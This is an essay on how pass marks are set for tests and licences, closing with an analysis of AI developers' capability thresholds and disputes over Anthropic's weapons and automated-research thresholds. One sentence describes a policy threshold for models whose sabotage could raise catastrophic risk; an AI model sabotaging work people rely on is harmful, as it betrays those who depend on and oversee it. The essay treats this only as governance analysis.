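Some of the disagreement between judges comes from factual mistakes, because they are partly guessing how hard the questions are. Similarly, if one nurse guesses that a patient weighs 70 kilograms and another guesses 90, the patient's weight isn't arbitrary. At least one nurse is wrong, and weighing the patient will show which. The medical educators in the 1984 study also estimated how typical graduates would do on each question. When Hughes and colleagues compared these estimates with real results, no judge came within 10 percentage points on even half of the questions. Better information about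 candidates can correct such mistakes.

Measurement can't settle how much a borderline candidate ought to know. If North Carolina's counsellors and teachers wanted different things from the state's students, no instrument could show which group was right. Subkoviak, Kane and Duncan (2002) make a related point about Nedelsky's method. Its lower cut scores don't show that it is less accurate, because the studies had no correct score to compare them with. For the same reason, the studies don't show that Angoff's higher scores are right.

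Disagreement doesn't show that anybody was capricious, either. Both panels of Malaysian dentists seem to have taken the task seriously, and each could probably have defended its ratings. The school with 39 identical ratings shows that judges can agree without being careful.

The studies do establish that a candidate's result can depend on choices that have little to do with competence, such as which method the organisers knew or which specialists were free that week. On Andrew and Hecht's exam, someone with 60 percent would have passed under one method and failed under the other. If the organisers had no reason to prefer either method, they had no reason to pass this candidate rather than fail them, and the cut score was underdetermined across a 23-point range. An agency that knows about these studies and still adopts the first panel's number without checking it is closer to acting capriciously,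 because it is ignoring a good reason to look further.

The gap between the highest and lowest results can exaggerate the range of defensible standards, however, because panels sometimes produce numbers that can't be defended. Shepard quotes three researchers who had seen expert committees set levels that would have failed more than half the candidates, though all the candidates had finished accredited courses and supervised fieldwork and the researchers thought the great majority were competent. Likewise, a standard that fails 86 percent of final-year medical students is more likely to be a bad standard than evidence that most of them are incompetent. Outside evidence of this sort can rule out the extremes, and the medical board would then have been choosing among failure rates of 3.5, 6.0 and 8.3 percent.

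## Deriving a cut score from costs and outcomes

A medical board that could defend failing 3.5, 6 or 8.3 percent of its candidates might try to calculate which rate would do the least harm. Two of the six families of methods in Glass's survey were meant to allow this. One, decision theory, starts from the harm done by passing or failing the wrong people. The other, which Glass called "operations research", starts from how well people do later, after learning a subject to different levels.

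### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Suppose a college could find out which of its applicants would graduate if it admitted them. An entrance test with a cut score then has four possible outcomes. Two are correct decisions: passing someone who would graduate and failing someone who would drop out. The false positives pass and then drop out, and the false negatives fail although they would have graduated. Glass wrote α for the cost of a false negative and β for the cost of a false positive. The tester looks for the cut score that makes this fraction as small as possible:

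(α × false negatives + β × false positives) / correct decisions

Decision theorists more often minimise just the top line, which is the expected cost of the mistakes.

For example, suppose 1,000 candidates apply for a licence, half of them competent. Scores follow a bell curve centred on 70 for the competent candidates and on 50 for the others, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. At a score of 60 there are as many competent candidates as incompetent ones, so a board that raises the cut score slightly from there fails one more competent person for each additional incompetent person it keeps out. At 63.5 there are two competent candidates for every incompetent one, so raising the cut score further is worthwhile only if passing an incompetent candidate is more than twice as bad as failing a competent one.

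In general, the ratio of competent to incompetent candidates at a score of x is e^((x − 60)/5). The expected cost is lowest where this ratio equals β/α, which gives

cut score = 60 + 5 ln(β/α)

| Cost of a false positive, compared with a false negative | Cut score | Competent candidates who fail (of 500) | Incompetent candidates who pass (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60 | 79 | 79 |
| Twice as high | 63.5 | 128 | 45 |
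| Three times as high | 65.5 | 163 | 30 |
| Ten times as high | 71.5 | 280 | 8 |

Minimising Glass's whole fraction gives slightly lower cut scores, about 62.9 for a ratio of two and 69.8 for a ratio of ten. The first row corresponds to the usual contrasting-groups method, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad unless someone deliberately moves the cut score.

The board cannot choose a row from the table alone. Glass said the tester would have to compare the dollar cost of passing a student who later drops out of college with the dollar cost of failing one who would have graduated. He expected people's answers to vary a lot. He wrote that the arbitrariness in this method "is not encountered until the final stage, but inevitably, it is encountered".

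Glass is right that the ratio is a judgment. Shepard agreed, and complained that the method's inventors gave almost no advice on choosing it. For a high school diploma, someone has to weigh a marginal student's job prospects against the harm to everyone else if employers stop trusting diplomas. She wrote that administrators may be sure a false positive is worse than a false negative without knowing whether it is 1.5 times as bad or three times as bad.

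### How much the ratio matters

In the example, those administrators' uncertainty moves the cut score by about 3.5 marks. It should be 62 if a false positive is 1.5 times as bad as a false negative, and 65.5 if it is three times as bad. Any two people whose ratios differ by a factor of two will get cut scores 3.5 marks apart, because the formula uses the logarithm of the ratio. Many of the panels and methods that researchers have compared produced cut scores much further apart than that.

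The expected cost also changes slowly near its minimum. Suppose the board treats the two mistakes as equally bad and sets the cut score at 60, when a false positive is really twice as bad as a false negative. The expected cost is then only about 9 percent higher than at the best cut score, 63.5. But if a false positive is ten times as bad, the expected cost at 60 is more than twice the minimum, so the board needs at least a rough idea of the ratio.

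Shepard recommended trying ratios such as 2-to-1 and 3-to-1 to see how the passing rate changed. Wainer and Grabovsky (2017), in *The Cut-Score Operating Function*, later proposed a graph for a similar purpose. It plots the error rate at each possible cut score, under more than one way of weighing the errors, so a board can see where a small change in the cut score makes a large difference.

But a difference of 3.5 marks matters to the candidates. Moving the cut score from 60 to 63.5 fails about 84 more people in 1,000, roughly 50 of them competent and 35 incompetent. The size of the shift depends on how well the test separates the two groups. If they averaged 65 and 55 instead of 70 and 50, doubling the ratio would move the cut score by about 7 marks. The cut score therefore depends more on the board's values when the test separates the groups poorly.

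### Is a stated ratio capricious?

A board might give reasons for a ratio of two, such as how badly an incompetent practitioner could hurt someone, whether new licence holders work under supervision, and how soon a candidate who fails can try again. If candidates can retake the test next month, a false negative does less harm and the cut score should be higher. These reasons bear on the purpose of the licence, so a ratio based on them is judgmental but not capricious.

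Stating the ratio also lets other people challenge it. A candidates' association could ask why 50 competent people should be denied a licence to keep out 35 others, and the board would have to defend that trade-off. If the board published only a pass mark of 63.5, the association might not know that the board had made a trade-off.

People can also use the formula in reverse, to find the ratio of costs that a cut score implies. In the example, a cut score of 70 has the lowest expected cost only if a false positive is about 7.4 times as bad as a false negative. A board that chose 70 because it is the customary pass mark has acted as if it believed this, even if it never stated a ratio and perhaps none of its members believe it.

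A board can still choose its ratio carelessly. The expert who always set the mark at two-thirds could just as easily have always set β/α at 2. Careful people may also still disagree after hearing all the arguments, since candidates suffer from false negatives and the public suffers from false positives, so the arguments probably don't settle on a single ratio in most real cases. But whether a false positive is twice or three times as bad as a false negative seems easier to debate in public than whether the pass mark should be 63 or 65, because people outside the profession can understand the question.

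### What the decision theorists answered

Glass's second objection was that somebody has to decide what counts as competent before anyone can count the mistakes. The example leaves out this decision by supposing that 500 candidates are competent. Glass compared the statisticians who took the decision for granted to R. A. Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, asking farmers to design experiments so that he would have some data to analyse.

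The psychometrician Wim van der Linden replied in *Some Thoughts on the Use of Decision Theory to Set Cutoff Scores* (1984) that Glass "mistakenly classifies decision theory as a standard-setting method" and then blames the theory for resting on a standard.

Van der Linden distinguished two numbers that people often confuse. The mastery standard is a point on the scale of true scores, the scores people would get if the test had no chance error. In his view, Angoff's and Nedelsky's methods produce this number. But the board sees only scores that include chance error, so it also has to decide which observed score is enough evidence that a candidate has reached the standard. Decision theory is for this second step. Van der Linden and Mellenbergh's *Optimal cutting scores using a linear loss function* treats the value that separates suitable from unsuitable examinees as "fixed in advance".

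Van der Linden is right about what the theory does, but Glass had largely said the same thing. He called the statisticians' answers "correct and valid given the premises" and complained that nobody had justified the premises. Shepard also thought these methods only translated an existing standard into a cut score. Van der Linden's defence therefore supports using the theory to deal with chance error, but concedes that the theory can't replace a panel's judgment about competence.

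The second step can still make a large difference. If 800 of the 1,000 candidates were competent and the two mistakes were equally bad, the best cut score would fall from 60 to about 53, because a low score in a mostly competent group is more likely to be due to bad luck. If only 200 were competent, the best cut score would rise to about 67. This is the opposite of grading on a curve, where a strong group makes it harder to pass.

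It also means that someone who scores 60 could pass one year and fail the next, although the mastery standard hasn't changed. Hambleton had objected to California's pass mark because a result shouldn't depend on who else takes the test. He and a co-author raised the problem of the changing cut score in the article van der Linden was answering, and pointed out that students need to know the target beforehand. Van der Linden saw an advantage in the change, since classes that stopped working would face a higher cut score. He also suggested announcing a range in advance, or estimating the group's ability before the test and fixing the cut score then.

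He also suggested a minimax rule, which minimizes the worst possible expected loss. In the example, with a false positive twice as bad as a false negative, this rule gives a cut score of about 62.3 however many candidates are competent. A fixed mark like this seems fairer for a licence, even if it leads to a few more mistakes, but choosing between the rules requires another judgment.

The board must also choose how the cost of a mistake depends on its size. With a single α and a single β, passing someone who narrowly misses the standard is as bad as passing someone far below it. Van der Linden and Mellenbergh used a linear loss, which grows in proportion to the distance from the standard. If the standard is a true score of 70, failing someone whose true score is 71 then costs a tenth as much as failing someone whose true score is 80. This makes sense for the public, which loses little by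 doing without a barely competent practitioner. But the person at 71 loses the same career as the person at 80, so a board that cares about candidates has a reason to prefer the simpler, constant costs.

According to van der Linden, decision theory had become the basic paradigm of research on mastery testing by 1984. Shepard doubted that it would be much use in practice. She thought classroom teachers would find it too cumbersome, and licensing boards usually had no outside measure of success for which a standard had already been set. But she thought boards could weigh the two errors when adjusting a cut score they had set in another way.

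### Block's algebra lesson

The outcome methods seem more ambitious because they don't rely on a panel to say who is competent. In principle, a researcher would teach similar groups of pupils until one group could answer 10 percent of the questions on a test, another 15 percent, and so on up to 100. The researcher would later measure an outcome worth having, such as how much the pupils remembered or what they earned at age 40. The cut score would be the test score of the group with the best outcome.

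James Block tried a small version of this in 1972, using an idea that Bormuth had applied to the readability of teaching materials. He had 91 eighth-graders learn matrix algebra in five groups of nearly equal size. Pupils in four groups studied and reviewed the lesson until they could answer 65, 75, 85 or 95 percent of the questions on a mastery test. The fifth group simply studied the lesson and took the test. All the pupils then took a separate 20-item achievement test and filled in a questionnaire about their attitude to algebra.

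The 95 percent group did best on the achievement test, and the 85 percent group had the best attitude. Block concluded that he could have set a mastery standard for the lesson with a model relating the two results.

Achievement alone would not have given him a useful cut score. If pupils who learn more of the lesson always do better later, the best level is 100 percent, which Glass called "an impossible level of perfection". To get a lower cut score, the researcher needs an outcome that rises and then falls as pupils learn more. Shepard found it hard to imagine a cognitive task on which people do worse because they know more.

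A curve that rises and then goes flat would also help, since a teacher could reasonably stop where further learning brings no benefit. Glass accepted this argument but doubted that anyone would often find a curve with a sharp corner. Robert Glaser and John Tukey told him of two cases that looked a little like one. Children aged six to eight can learn to do single-digit addition with about 70 percent accuracy, and more training doesn't help until they are older. Telephone operators never get beyond 98 percent, however intensively they train. But these are limits on what training can achieve. They don't show that the level reached is good enough, since a child who gets three sums in ten wrong still can't add reliably.

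Block hoped to solve the problem by using two outcomes. If achievement keeps rising while attitude eventually gets worse, their total can peak below 100 percent, at a point that depends on how much each outcome counts. Suppose going from 85 to 95 percent mastery raised achievement by 2 marks and lowered the attitude score by 3 points. The higher level would be better only if a mark were worth more than one and a half attitude points, which the experiment can't determine. Glass compared this choice of weights to the choice of α and β.

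Even so, Block's results narrow the choice more than Glass acknowledged. Glass accepted that achievement did not fall as the required level rose, so pupils held to 85 percent did at least as well as those held to 65 or 75 percent, and they also had the best attitude. If these results are reliable, someone who cares only about achievement and attitude has no reason to prefer 65 or 75, however they weight the two. The weights matter only for choosing between 85 and 95, or perhaps a level in between that Block didn't test.

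The results may not be reliable, however. With about 18 pupils in each group, two groups' averages could easily differ by half a standard deviation by chance, and Glass didn't find the bend in the attitude curve convincing. The comparison also leaves out the time pupils spend getting from 75 to 85 percent, time they could have spent on something else. D'Albro (1980), in *The Effects of Fixed and Ascending Criteria on Achievement*, looked at study efficiency as well as achievement and attitude, but anyone who wants a single cut score from these three outcomes has to decide how much each one counts.

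Shepard lists Block, for his 1978 response to Glass, among those who acknowledged that standard setting is judgmental. This was a substantial concession, because Block had tried to find a mastery level by experiment.

Teachers can use Block's approach informally. Shepard suggested that if many pupils who passed one unit struggle with the next, the teacher should first check for other causes, such as poor teaching or a missing skill that the test didn't cover, and then consider raising the pass mark. This is much harder for a high school diploma, because people don't agree on what later success it should lead to. Hambleton and Daniel Eignor, whom Shepard quotes, made the same point about minimum-competency tests, arguing that nobody can maximise an outcome that "can't be defined in any reasonable manner".

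## Is an imperfect cut score better than none?

A state has to grant or refuse each pupil a diploma, even if it can't calculate a pass mark because nobody can define the success that a diploma should lead to. Scriven's reply to Glass starts from such decisions. By Glass's account of their conversation, Scriven thought that going without standards causes more "injustice and ineptitude" than adopting arbitrary ones. Shepard sums up the reply, which Popham and Hambleton also gave, as "potentially flawed standards are better than none".

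Glass found the same attitude in a 1971 article by J. A. Emrick about Individually Prescribed Instruction, a teaching programme that required 85 percent on each of its more than 400 skill tests. Emrick saw no analytical or empirical justification for this, and suspected that 60 percent might show mastery of some skills while others required 90 percent or more. He concluded that the question was where to set each mark, but Glass wanted to ask first whether the tests should have pass marks at all.

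### What would replace the cut score

Shepard gives two reasons why an arbitrary cut score might be better than none. If somebody is going to pass and fail people anyway, a good test should improve the decisions, especially when decisions made without it would be just as arbitrary and less carefully considered. People may also work harder when they have a test to pass, so they may learn more even if hardly anyone fails.

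The earlier example of 1,000 licence candidates, half of them competent, supports the first reason. A board that licensed everybody would make 500 mistakes. With a cut score of 60 it would make about 158, and with a cut score of 50 or 70 about 261. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the board could set the cut score 10 marks too high or too low and still make about half as many mistakes as it would without the test.

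But a board without a test wouldn't have to license everybody. Suppose supervisors could tell whether a candidate was competent four times out of five. They would make 200 mistakes, so the test would lead to fewer mistakes with a cut score of 60 but more with one of 50 or 70. If the test were so poor that competent candidates averaged 61 and the others 59, instead of 70 and 50, even the best cut score would lead to about 460 mistakes. The board could also show the supervisors the scores and let them decide without a fixed mark. Whether a flawed cut score is better than none therefore depends on how good the test is and on who would decide without it.

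The argument about motivation is harder to assess, because it hardly depends on whether the cut score is in the right place. Dorn has often heard people defend testing as a way to give schools a kick in the pants. He objects that if the pressure matters more than the basis for it, testing specialists are helping to reform schools by deceiving the public. This is a fair objection to a state that says its pass mark separates competent pupils from incompetent ones when it chose the mark to frighten schools. A state that admitted it had picked a plausible mark to make people work harder wouldn't be deceiving anyone, though pupils and teachers might then take the mark less seriously.

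### Judging by change

Glass answered Scriven that "nothing may be safer and better than an arbitrary something". His evidence was a Florida district that changed its definition of mental retardation in the summer of 1975 and went back to the old one after a chaotic first month of school.

The case is awkward for Glass because the district never tried doing without a cut score. It ran separate classes, so somebody had to decide which pupils belonged in them, as Scriven would have pointed out. Glass thought the district should have planned to reduce the share of pupils in these classes from 10 percent to 8 or 7, either by lowering the IQ cut-off slightly or by asking the special education teachers which pupils were most ready to move. It could then have watched what happened before going further. The first option keeps the cut score, and the second replaces it with the opinions of teachers,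 who know the children better but whose decisions a parent might find harder to challenge. Glass's advice to change a rule in small steps is good, but it doesn't show that having no rule is safer.

Glass concluded more broadly that education has virtually no absolute standards of value, so people should replace "good" and "bad" with "better" and "worse". He trusted experiments that compare two groups, tests that compare pupils with a norm group, and assessments that follow results over time. Teachers may never agree whether an average of 62 percent on a reading test is good enough, but they will agree that 66 percent the next year is an improvement, provided the test is equally hard and the pupils are similar.

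Glass admitted that his proposal brings back "precisely the problem of a criterion score", because somebody has to decide how large a fall in scores calls for action and how large a rise is enough. He still thought the change was worth making, because people agree much more readily about improvement and decline than about absolute levels.

He seems right about school systems that test pupils every year. Officials may disagree about whether a two-point fall is serious, but they will agree that scores fell. His proposal is of little use to a dental board, though, because a candidate who has improved from very poor to poor still shouldn't get a licence, and a candidate taking the exam for the first time has no earlier score. Even in Florida, the administrators began by believing that 10 percent was too many, which is a judgment about a level.

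### Shepard's two conditions

Shepard found the practical reply compelling but thought it might not be true of every test. She set three conditions. The test must be valid, there must be evidence that somebody will sort people into passes and fails with or without it, and the benefits of the standard must outweigh the harm from misclassification.

Teachers constantly have to decide whether a pupil is ready for the next topic. Mistakes usually do little harm, because the teacher can soon correct them and a pupil held back too long is only bored for a while. A rough pass mark is therefore good enough, and Hambleton's defence of cut scores in teaching looks sound. But the benefit may also be small, since a teacher who knows the pupil can often decide without the mark. Shepard doubted that teachers would ever be able to use formal methods to decide when to press ahead despite gaps in a pupil's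 knowledge. She also thought annual tests for promotion to the next grade were more like certification, because all pupils must pass the same test at the same time and any extra help comes late.

Licensing boards meet the first condition easily. They often have a good case on the second too, because an incompetent practitioner can do serious harm. The case for requiring a test for a high school diploma is more doubtful. The state has to decide who receives a diploma, but it already has course grades to go by, so the test is an additional hurdle. Linn lists effects that other researchers had suggested. The test might restore the meaning of the diploma and make teachers and pupils try harder. It might also lead more pupils to drop out, and schools might start to treat the minimum as the most they need to teach.

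Research could show which of these effects occur and how large they are. In 1980 Shepard wrote that people believed the benefits of standards outweighed the drawbacks, and she called this "a researchable question". The National Institute of Education had recently commissioned an evaluation of the competency tests, and she hoped it would determine whether pupils who barely passed would have known less under the old graduation requirements. So many states had adopted the tests before anyone had good evidence on the second condition.

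### Bounding the score and the failure rate

For certification, Shepard wanted judges to look at both the test questions and the likely passing rate. A board that considers only the passing rate may license incompetent doctors when their class is weak. If it considers only the questions, it may fail half a medical school.

Georgia's teacher examination shows that a board can make the second mistake even when it is trying to be lenient. Nobody seems to have worked out beforehand how many candidates would reach the original pass mark, which was already minimal. Even after the state lowered it, too few candidates passed to fill the available jobs, so the state chose a new mark based mostly on the demand for teachers.

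Hofstee's compromise method makes judges consider the consequences in advance. They choose four numbers:

- the highest cut score they would require, which would satisfy them even if every student reached it at the first attempt
- the lowest cut score they would accept, even if no student reached it at the first attempt
- the highest failure rate they would accept
- the lowest failure rate they would accept

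Hofstee warned that if the minimum failure rate were set at zero, the next year's students would quickly adapt to such a lenient exam.

Suppose the judges choose cut scores of 60 and 70 and failure rates of 5 and 25 percent. The organisers draw a graph with the cut score along the bottom and the failure rate up the side. They join the point for the lowest cut score and highest failure rate to the point for the highest cut score and lowest failure rate. This gives the line

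failure rate = 25 − 2 × (cut score − 60)

They then plot the percentage of candidates who would actually fail at each possible cut score. This curve rises as the line falls, and the cut score is where the two cross. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10, the line and the curve cross at about 65, and about 15 percent of the candidates fail.

The table compares this method with two simpler rules for groups of different ability.

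| Candidates' average score | Failure rate with a fixed cut score of 65 | Hofstee's cut score and failure rate | Cut score that fails a fixed 16 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 24% | 63 (19%) | 62 |
| 75 | 16% | 65 (15%) | 65 |
| 80 | 7% | 67 (10%) | 70 |

Hofstee's cut score rises with the ability of the group, but only about half as much as it would under a fixed failure rate. A smaller share of candidates therefore fails in a strong group than in a weak one, and candidates in a weak group can't pass merely by being typical of their year.

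Hofstee's method can fail to produce a cut score. If the candidates averaged only 65, about 31 percent of them would fail even at a cut score of 60, so the line and the curve wouldn't cross within the judges' limits. The judges would then have to accept a lower mark or more failures. Georgia was probably in this position. With scores from a trial of the test, officials could have used the method to face this choice before anyone's job depended on it, though the method wouldn't have given the state more competent teachers.

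The judges may need an ordinary standard-setting method to choose some of Hofstee's four numbers. Korte (1987), in *A Comparison of Four Methods for Setting C min. and C max*, compared four methods, including Angoff's and contrasting groups, for choosing only the lowest and highest cut scores for a Midwestern school district's graduation tests.

Shepard nevertheless had a good argument for this kind of compromise. Judges usually find a wide range of credible cut scores within which they can't say whether a candidate is competent, and she thought the sensible way to choose from that range was to consider the passing rate. A panel that could defend any mark from 62 to 70 might therefore choose 64 because the state is short of teachers, or because it can't afford remedial lessons for everyone who would fail if the mark were 70. These reasons don't show that a candidate who scores 64 is competent,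 but they are relevant to the decision the state has to make, so the choice isn't capricious.

### Cut scores that no decision requires

Shepard rejected cut scores for evaluating educational programmes. Her first condition fails there, because nobody has to pass or fail individual pupils to find out whether a school is teaching well. She criticised programmes that require 80 percent of their pupils to reach the mastery mark on at least 80 percent of the objectives. Such a rule combines several arbitrary marks and shows little about whether the pupils are learning as much as they should. It also does not count progress by pupils who stay on the same side of the line. She preferred to compare averages, along with the scores that divide the pupils into quarters.

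By 2003 Linn thought governments were often setting performance standards that no decision required. He had identified four uses of standards: urging people to greater effort, giving examples of educational goals, holding schools to account and certifying pupils. He considered cut scores essential only for certification. An official planning group had defined performance standards as specifying "how good is good enough", but Linn observed that it hadn't answered the question "good enough for what?"

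Standards with no clear purpose tended to be high. In 1990, a fourth-grader had to reach about the 87th percentile to count as proficient in mathematics on NAEP. Ambitious standards did limited harm as long as nobody suffered for missing them. The No Child Left Behind Act introduced sanctions for missing them, but it let each state define "proficient". States that had set high standards now had to either keep a target they couldn't realistically reach or face accusations of lowering their standards.

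Each state also had to calculate a starting point, the percentage of proficient pupils from which its schools had to improve. In fourth-grade reading, the starting points ran from 13.6 percent in California to 77.5 percent in Colorado. Linn used NAEP, a test common to the states, to check whether pupils differed that much. In eighth-grade mathematics, North Carolina's starting point was 74.6 percent and Arizona's was 7 percent, but on NAEP 30 percent of North Carolina's pupils and 21 percent of Arizona's were proficient. A starting point usually reflects a low-scoring school and not the state's average, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, most of the gap between the two states' starting points must come from their tests and their definitions of proficiency.

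Linn proposed measuring progress by "percent above cut", with the cut score set at a percentile from a base year, such as the 2003 median. If 75 percent of a state's pupils scored above that median in 2014, the state would clearly have improved. The median would be a convention, like the LD50 in toxicology, so nobody would have to claim that the median pupil of 2003 knew enough. If every state used its own median, however, the results would show which state had improved most but not which had the best readers.

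Even the percentage of pupils above the median depends on where the line is. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of pupils above the old median rises from 50 to 54 percent, but the share above the old 87th percentile rises only from 13 to about 15. The same improvement looks almost twice as large at the median. Linn also suggested dividing the rise in the average score by the standard deviation in the base year. This gives 0.1 wherever a state has put its pass mark, because it doesn't use a cut score.

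Linn was right that the government could have measured schools' progress without calling any pupil proficient. But it also wanted to penalise schools that improved too slowly, so it would still have needed a cut score for how much a school had to improve. If it had required a gain of 0.05 standard deviations a year, a school that gained 0.04 would have failed.

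## The complaint that AI capability thresholds lack a principled basis

AI models also improve by degrees, but most of a developer's decisions about them are yes or no, such as whether to release a model and whether to add a stronger safeguard. A capability threshold ties these decisions to a level of ability that the company names in advance. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It describes the policies' thresholds as points at which specific abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations".

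It makes sense to write the threshold before seeing a model's test results, for the same reason that Nedelsky wanted judges to settle his constant k before they saw any scores. A company that has just spent heavily on a model would like to conclude that it is safe to sell, and if the results were already known, that wish could influence where the company set the threshold.

### What the thresholds require

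Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Another threshold covers models that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by the models could make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

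The last threshold is for automated research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It will do the same if there is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as ability that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability as ability that could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level it must do this during development, whether or not it plans a release.

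Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is meant to address severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026, the company updated an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) to say that it was adding "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

Specialists in educational testing would recognise all of these as performance standards. The AI companies mostly wait until they have a particular model to judge before working out which test results would meet the standard. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

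### Judging Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, after deciding that the model hadn't reached CB-2, the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results behind the decision.

Participants used Mythos 5.2 to work on one of two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days. The estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, had been 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

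But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work and cited papers that had little to do with the problem. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at searching the literature and at computation but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

The decision wasn't capricious, because these findings bear on the threshold. A model that can't tell a good plan from a bad one is a poor substitute for a world-leading specialist, however many days of reading it saves. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody had said what higher number would have changed it, such as whether a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough or it would have taken an 8.

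One way to find out would be a version of the contrasting-groups method. Teams advised by a real specialist could do the same exercise, and the graders could score their reports without knowing who had written them. A score of 3 would be reassuring if those teams averaged 8, but not if they averaged 4. This wouldn't produce a uniquely correct cut score, but it would give people outside the company some idea of how close the model was.

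Mowshowitz has another worry, a practical form of the paradox of the heap. Each new model is only modestly better than the last, so each time it seems reasonable to say that nothing important has changed. In September, Anthropic had also decided, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 met the lower threshold but not the higher one (*System Card*, 2026). A developer that compares each model with its predecessor could keep reaching the same conclusion indefinitely. It needs to compare the model with the specialist named in the threshold. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that the present tests would reveal a sudden change in advance.

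### "Significant" and other elastic words

Critics make several complaints about capability thresholds, and they don't all mean the same thing by "arbitrary". The simplest complaint is that the wording is vague. Many thresholds depend on whether a model provides "significant" uplift, which is the extra success a person has at a harmful task because of the model's help. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the largest developers founded, granted in May 2025 that developers have to judge for themselves what counts as significant.

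Suppose 2 percent of biology students can complete some dangerous laboratory procedure on their own, and 5 percent can with a model's help. The model more than doubles the success rate, but 95 percent of students still fail. Two companies could disagree about whether this increase is significant without either misusing the word.

This complaint is about underdetermination. "Significantly help" excludes a model that only repeats a textbook and clearly includes one that could guide most students through the whole procedure, but it doesn't settle the wide range of cases in between. A careful company and a careless one could both use this wording, so the wording alone doesn't show that anyone has been capricious.

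Developers can narrow the range, and Anthropic has partly done so for the higher weapons threshold. It explains in footnotes that the team using the model might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates. The specialists the model replaces might number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapons would have to be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The lower threshold has no comparable notes on what "significantly" means.

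Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on wording. In February 2026 Anthropic described it as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that some readers might take this to mean that its researchers had become twice as productive. In April it explained that it meant AI capabilities as a whole improving twice as fast.

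The two readings differ greatly. In Anthropic's own example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so "effective" computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Twice the normal progress means two such years in one, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, the efficiency of algorithms has to improve by the remaining factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3). That normally takes three years, so research on algorithms has to go three times as fast.

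Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so working three times as fast isn't enough to triple their output. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, tripling output without extra computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR, puts the requirement at roughly four to nine times, and thinks it has since risen to about ten because the easier discoveries have already been made. A company whose researchers had only doubled their productivity would be far below the threshold on the reading Anthropic chose.

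### Why a factor of two?

A precise number avoids vague wording, but someone has to justify it. In October 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and complained that specific numbers in them lacked rigorous justification. Glass made a very similar complaint about Mager's standard of seven equations in thirty minutes.

Anthropic's own record gives the complaint some support. Its first policy included a safety buffer, so that evaluations would give warning before a model with six times the effective computing power became dangerous. A good reason for wanting a buffer isn't necessarily a reason for choosing a factor of six. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't make such predictions confidently. It had relied on "empirical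 observations and rough predictions" instead.

The frameworks Kasirzadeh examined are now out of date. Anthropic replaced its first policy in the same month, and all three companies have since rewritten theirs. Anthropic has also dropped much of its earlier system of fixed safety levels and now asks for "a strong argument" that the risks are under control. This leaves fewer numbers to justify, but more of the decision depends on how words such as "strong" are interpreted. Anthropic's threshold for automated research still uses numbers, and in 2026 the company came close enough to one of them that outsiders argued about whether it had crossed it.

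The argument began with the quality of the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and didn't think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

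Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. The company's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

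METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who hadn't worked on the review or seen the private evidence, went further and concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. When the company then decided that Mythos 5.2 didn't trigger the threshold either, Mowshowitz accused it of gaslighting its readers.

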